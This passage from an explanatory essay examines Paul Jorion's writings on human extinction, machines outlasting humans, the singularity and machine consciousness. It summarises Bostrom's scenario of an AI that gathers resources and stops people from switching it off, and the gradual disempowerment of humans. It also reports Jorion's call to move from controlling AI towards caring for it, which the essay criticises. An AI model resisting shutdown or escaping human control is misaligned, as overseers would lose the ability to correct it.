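Jorion named no astronomers, but the online interview links to a Slate article about looking for signs of dead extraterrestrials. The research behind it was very probably *Observational signatures of self-destructive civilisations* (2015), by Adam Stevens, Duncan Forgan and Jack O'Malley-James. They considered ways humans could destroy themselves, including nuclear war and engineered disease, and worked out what a distant observer might see. Some of these disasters would alter a planet's atmosphere enough for the next generation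 of telescopes to detect. The interview also links to a Motherboard article on the idea that superintelligent robots are the dominant life form in the cosmos, which draws on the philosopher Susan Schneider's view that the most advanced alien civilisations have probably become machines. If these are Jorion's sources, he merged a search for the traces of disasters with a separate theory about what successful aliens turn into.

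Astronomers also kept looking for life. Breakthrough Listen, which began in 2015, is a large search for signals from civilisations that are still transmitting, and since 2021 NASA's Perseverance rover has been collecting Martian rocks that may hold traces of microbes. Looking for dead civilisations is also practical because some of their traces may last longer than their broadcasts did.

The talk of mourning is an interpretation, and even if it were correct, it would be evidence of researchers' mood, not of our prospects. If telescopes found many planets with wrecked atmospheres and none with thriving societies, we would have reason to think that civilisations like ours seldom last, but so far nobody has found either kind of planet.

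Jorion did not present the machines as a consolation for human extinction. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with their technology and eventually move their minds into it. Jorion thought this quest for immortality showed how unable we are to face our end. That inability may explain why people want to believe Kurzweil, but it doesn't show that his prediction is wrong.

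A better objection is that copying a woman's mind would not keep her alive. If a computer received a perfect copy of her memories and habits during her lifetime, she could chat with the copy, but she would still die. Kurzweil considers this problem and replies that technology could replace her brain little by little, with no moment at which she stops being herself. Jorion gave Belmont no answer to that argument. Since Jorion regards human speech as automatic, it is hard to see what he would say the replacement brain lacked.

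### Extinction without a hostile machine

In Jorion's account, machines replace humans by outlasting them rather than by turning on them. People ruin the conditions they live in, and the machines remain because they need neither air nor water.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI that causes harm by pursuing its goals. Almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. In Bostrom's best-known example, a system built only to make paperclips converts the Earth into paperclips. The system doesn't have to hate humans to do this, but it does have to be powerful enough to overcome them, whereas Jorion's machines don't need that power.

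*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes people losing influence step by step. Governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If machines do the work and their owners pay the taxes, the state loses little by neglecting its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think similar changes in the economy, culture and politics would reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them. People might eventually lose what they need to stay alive.

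This explains how losing jobs could lead to people's deaths, which Jorion's argument does not. It also exposes a weakness in the Sismondi tax. The tax would give citizens an income, but it would also free the state from depending on their work, so they would have to rely on political rights or goodwill to keep receiving the money.

### Could machines keep themselves going?

Some machines would keep working after humans died out. A solar-powered weather station would go on recording temperatures for years. The Voyager 1 space probe has worked since 1977 without a repair visit, although engineers on Earth still send it instructions. But lasting successors to humans would have to replace their own worn-out parts, which means running mines, power stations and chip factories.

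Chips fail often. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, about one every three hours. Nearly four-fifths came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled most of the restarts, but replacement processors have to be manufactured. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, each with more than 100,000 parts. Machines also need power. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, estimates that the biggest AI data center in operation has 946 megawatts of computing equipment, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

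The closest thing to machines that reproduce is found in the factories of the Japanese company Fanuc, where robots build other robots and can reportedly run for up to 30 days without supervision. People and other companies still supply the materials and electricity.

Machines able to run this whole chain in a ruined climate could also keep some humans alive, by cooling shelters and growing food under lamps. Everyone would then die out only if the machines, or the institutions in charge of them, let it happen, which brings the argument back to Bostrom or Kulveit. If machines can't run the chain, most of them would stop working within decades of our disappearance.

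## How was the book received, and how did Jorion's view change?

Press comment on the 2016 book is hard to find. The clearest dated response is Belmont's interview, written for the website Nom de Zeus and published in the French HuffPost. He thought Jorion borrowed as much from Jacques Attali, a former presidential adviser, as from the left-wing economists Frédéric Lordon and Thomas Piketty. He found the book's attack on capitalism subtler than the usual political attacks, and said it left humanity no chance.

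Belmont joked about the gloom but challenged little of the argument. He asked whether progress in robotics means that robots will replace people, and Jorion cited AlphaGo in his answer. Belmont didn't ask how the last survivors would die. The interview is evidence that Jorion could interest a general audience, but not that any specialist found his case convincing.

Some criticism of other French books on collapse also bears on Jorion. In *«Une autre fin du monde est possible»... vraiment?* ("'Another end of the world is possible'... really?"), Bouillaud (2019), a political scientist in Grenoble, reviewed a book by Servigne, Stevens and Gauthier Chapelle. He accepted that enormous difficulties lie ahead, but the book's advice to grieve, enjoy the time that remains and invent a new spirituality exasperated him. He compared it to the orchestra playing on the Titanic. He expected a collapsing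 world to be violent and cruel, and to favour well-organised groups determined to survive by any means.

Jorion did not overlook violence, since he expected a nuclear war. But Bouillaud also complained that the three collapsologists ignored what powerful people would do to keep their way of life. He wrote that history shows people can live comfortably in a poor world if they have force on their side. This objection is awkward for Jorion, who was counting on the rich to help.

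In August 2018, Jorion announced an international lobby for the survival of the species in *Un lobby pour La Survie de l'espèce* (Jorion, 2018). He asked business people whether they had considered what human extinction would do to their companies. This appeal works only if they expect extinction, because an investor who expects only a collapse can buy a bunker and hire guards. Jorion knew of this thinking, since his website lists a post about the American writer Douglas Rushkoff's essay on the survival of the richest. Rushkoff describes meeting wealthy financiers who asked how to keep control of their guards after a catastrophe.

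### Machines as the best plausible outcome

Fayard published Jorion's *Défense et illustration du genre humain* ("Defence and illustration of the human race") in 2018. In its abstract, Jorion wrote that the most optimistic of the plausible scenarios had changed from intelligent machines serving us to their replacing us altogether. He thought this would be an extraordinary feat, because only humans had extended life into technology, but life in that form would continue without us.

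This ranking makes sense only if the other plausible outcomes are at least as bad for humans. If everyone dies either way, an Earth with working machines may seem better than one without them, though it is hard to say for whom unless the machines can enjoy anything. Jorion later came to believe that machines are conscious, which would answer this question, but he doesn't use that belief in the abstract.

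He also called for a team of people who refuse to be replaced, which is consistent with his ranking. A patient told to expect either death or paralysis can prefer paralysis and still ask for a treatment that seldom works. Jorion accepted that saving the species might be impossible, but he wanted incontrovertible proof before anyone gave up. Nobody could prove this while people were still alive and trying, so in practice his rule means never giving up.

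The team would build on human achievements, from reciprocity to technological genius. Jorion thought that China, over thirty-five centuries, and the West, over twenty-five, had each discovered an important part of the solution, and that people should now combine the two parts. He wanted there to be future generations, whereas Bouillaud argued that people who are certain of the coming storms should at least not have children, to spare them the suffering. If everyone took that advice, humanity would die out in about a century without any catastrophe.

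### Remedies and a pandemic

Starting in November 2018, Jorion gave six lectures at the Catholic University of Lille on whether to declare a state of emergency for the human race. Vincent Burnand-Galpin, a student at ENSAE, a French school of statistics, offered to help him turn them into a book. *Comment sauver le genre humain* ("How to save the human race") came out in 2020, just as the first Covid-19 lockdown closed the shops. Jorion discussed the book that May in an interview with Lambrechts (2020) for L'Écho, *Oui, cette épidémie était prévisible* ("Yes, this epidemic was foreseeable").

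In the book, Jorion calls for a "universal constitution for the economy" that would guarantee the welfare state. Otherwise, he argued, people will keep saying that welfare depends on growth, which may come one year and not the next. He added that 85 per cent of annual growth went to the richest one per cent. He named no country or year for this figure, though it was a share of growth, unlike the 120 per cent he gave in 2016.

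He also wanted to bring back five-year plans. When Lambrechts objected that this recalled the Soviet Union, Jorion pointed to Belgium and France, which had planned their economies in the 1950s and 1960s and prospered. But those were decades of fast growth, so they are a poor precedent for an economy that has to consume less.

Jorion's criticism of accounting rules was newer. Company accounts treat wages as a cost, which reduces profit, and dividends as a share of the profit. A manager whose job is to raise profit therefore has a reason to cut wages but not dividends. Jorion objected that a small group of very large firms and the four big audit firms writes these rules, and he wanted the rules put under democratic control. He overstated the group's power, because the European Union has to adopt each international accounting standard before it binds European companies. But the rules matter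 for his larger argument, since they also let a company leave most of the damage it does to nature out of its accounts.

Jorion was dismissive of the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues from long-run statistics that human life has been getting better. He told Lambrechts that longer and healthier lives are no measure of how far the planet has deteriorated. That is roughly right, because people can live well for years while using up the natural resources they depend on.

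His remarks about Covid-19 are easier to check. He expected governments to reopen their economies too quickly and cause a second wave worse than the first. This happened in France, where about 30,000 people had died by the end of August 2020 and more than twice that number by the end of the year. He also thought that after a second wave governments would have no choice but to eradicate the virus, as China was trying to do. But vaccines arrived that winter, and China gave up on eradication in December 2022.

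Jorion thought a virus that was hard to beat would help his cause, because people would start to take the risk of extinction seriously. If the virus proved easy to beat, he feared they would conclude that technology had saved them and would save them from global warming too.

### The singularity and the conscious machine

By 2024 Jorion was himself counting on technology. He told L'Écho that the environment, dwindling resources and global warming require major technical solutions, and that artificial intelligence offers them. His list of environmental threats had barely changed, and he still wanted the Sismondi tax, but he now saw machines as part of the remedy, whereas in 2016 he had listed them as one of three losses of control.

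He cited AlphaFold as an example of what AI can do. It is a DeepMind program that predicts how proteins fold, which is useful for designing drugs. It is less clear how AI would remove the obstacles he had described in 2016. If AI helps engineers design a cheaper battery, people will buy it without a treaty requiring them to, but no program can make a government close a profitable coal mine.

The occasion for the interview was *L'avènement de la singularité* ("The advent of the singularity"), which Éditions Textuel published in March 2024. In the book, Jorion dates the singularity to 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. This doesn't fit his definition, in which AI races ahead because it can program itself. GPT-4 could write programs, but people designed and trained it, and it could not have built its successor alone. AI systems have since taken on much more of that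 work, which makes the idea more plausible, but the 2023 date still doesn't fit his definition.

Jorion also believes that the machine is conscious. L'Écho put to him an objection from Luc de Brabandere, a Belgian mathematician and business philosopher, who says a computer can simulate discomfort but can't feel it. De Brabandere says that a computer remains a pile of metal and plastic parts however well it imitates emotion, and that no machine will ever come up with a good title for a novel.

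Jorion replied that all this was true until GPT-4. A reader of his blog had posted a poem by Jacques Prévert, arguing that a machine could never match it. Jorion explained to the machine how Prévert worked, and on the third try, he says, it wrote a better poem than Prévert's.

The poem may count against the remark about novel titles, although Jorion coached the machine and then judged the result himself. It is not evidence against the objection about feeling, because GPT-4 ran on the same sort of hardware as earlier programs. If a pile of parts could not feel anything in 2022, a better poem in 2023 is no reason to think it could. De Brabandere's argument also has a gap. A brain is a pile of cells, so he would need to explain why cells can feel when chips can't.

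A reply to a reader, below the interview on Jorion's website, contains a theory of how a language model could be conscious. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman distinguished primary consciousness, which people share with other animals, from a higher-order kind that came with language. According to the reply, language models skipped the primary kind and acquired the higher-order kind by learning to use language as well as people do. This assumes that mastering language brings awareness. Jorion's own theory that speech is automatic gives a reason to doubt that, because if people can talk without meaning to, fluent talk is weak evidence that a machine is aware of anything.

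Jorion also had a business interest in the subject. In June 2022 he co-founded Pribor, a company in Paris, with Manuel Guérin, a businessman from the oil industry who had read his blog. An earlier attempt, with a small laboratory in Milan, had failed to win European funding. Pribor had three people in 2024. It rebuilt ANELLA with modern tools to develop what it calls Self-Aware Machines, which are meant to be based on an understanding of the human psyche rather than on the probability that one word follows another. ChatGPT, which convinced Jorion that the singularity had come, uses the probabilistic approach that Pribor had set out to avoid.

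Others who thought machines had overtaken them were less cheerful than Jorion. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google and was warning about the technology, and the writer Douglas Hofstadter was despondent. Jorion found their remarks a little sad and called the prospect "extraordinarily exciting" because of the opportunities it created.

Jorion (2024) went further in an essay from the same week, *The Prince and the Honest Man Facing the Singularity*, where he disputed the common belief that a superior intelligence would want to get rid of humanity. He attributed this belief to the gloom of a species that has never recovered from learning that all its members will die, and must now accept that it is no longer the cleverest. That may explain why some people are afraid, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. It also doesn't address Bostrom's paperclip example, in which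 the machine bears people no ill will.

Most of the essay concerns OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him four days later, after 745 of the 770 employees had threatened to resign. Jorion supposed that the two sides were fighting over whether to reveal the singularity. He compared the board members who feared AI to Machiavelli's Prince, who keeps control by warning of panic, and portrayed Altman as an honest man who wanted openness. His main evidence was two remarks Altman had made publicly around the time of his dismissal, one about pushing back "the veil of ignorance" and one about whether people saw the new systems as a tool or a creature, but any promising result could have prompted them. The board had also accused Altman of a lack of candour, which conflicts with Jorion's portrayal of him. Three days after the date of the essay,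 OpenAI published an outside law firm's findings that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about safety or the pace of development.

### Benevolence instead of rules

Jorion kept explaining the singularity to general audiences, including in a January 2025 appearance on the French business channel *Xerfi Canal* (Jorion, 2025). His website also began to publish AI-generated texts. One, which Jorion posted under the name of ChatGPT 5.1, a model OpenAI released in November 2025, argues that ChatGPT has at least a "proto-consciousness". A language model learns from what people write about their inner lives, so it could produce such an article whether or not it had an inner life.

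Jorion returns to extinction in later posts. In *AIs and humans*, he writes that human survival among superintelligences will depend less on our ability to impose rules on them than on whether they feel a kind of friendship for us, unequal but genuine. This is a change from 2016, when his argument did not depend on what the machines thought of people. It also weakens his 2024 complaint about gloomy people, because if our survival depends on the goodwill of machines, it is reasonable to worry that they may not have any.

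In *Why I wrote Rethinking Intelligence in the Age of Artificial Minds*, Jorion raises a milder possibility, that AI will leave humanity alone because we are no longer worth talking to. That would hurt our pride, but we could still grow food. Being ignored would kill people only if they had come to depend on machines for food and water, or if the machines took the land.

The post introduces a book that Palgrave Macmillan announced for July 2026. In *Rethinking Intelligence in the Age of Artificial Minds*, Jorion (2026) treats intelligence as arising between minds that work together, as when a doctor and a chatbot reach a diagnosis that neither would have reached alone. He therefore wants people to move from controlling AI towards caring for it, under what the subtitle calls a covenant between humans and AI. Such a covenant would require both sides to keep their word, although in 2016 Jorion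 said that people never carry out the treaties they sign.

In August 2025, Hinton similarly suggested giving AI systems a kind of maternal instinct towards people. But he left that task to the developers, which poses a difficulty for Jorion's contrast between benevolence and rules. Companies already influence how their models treat people when they decide what behaviour to reward in training. Governments could therefore promote benevolence in machines by making rules for those companies.
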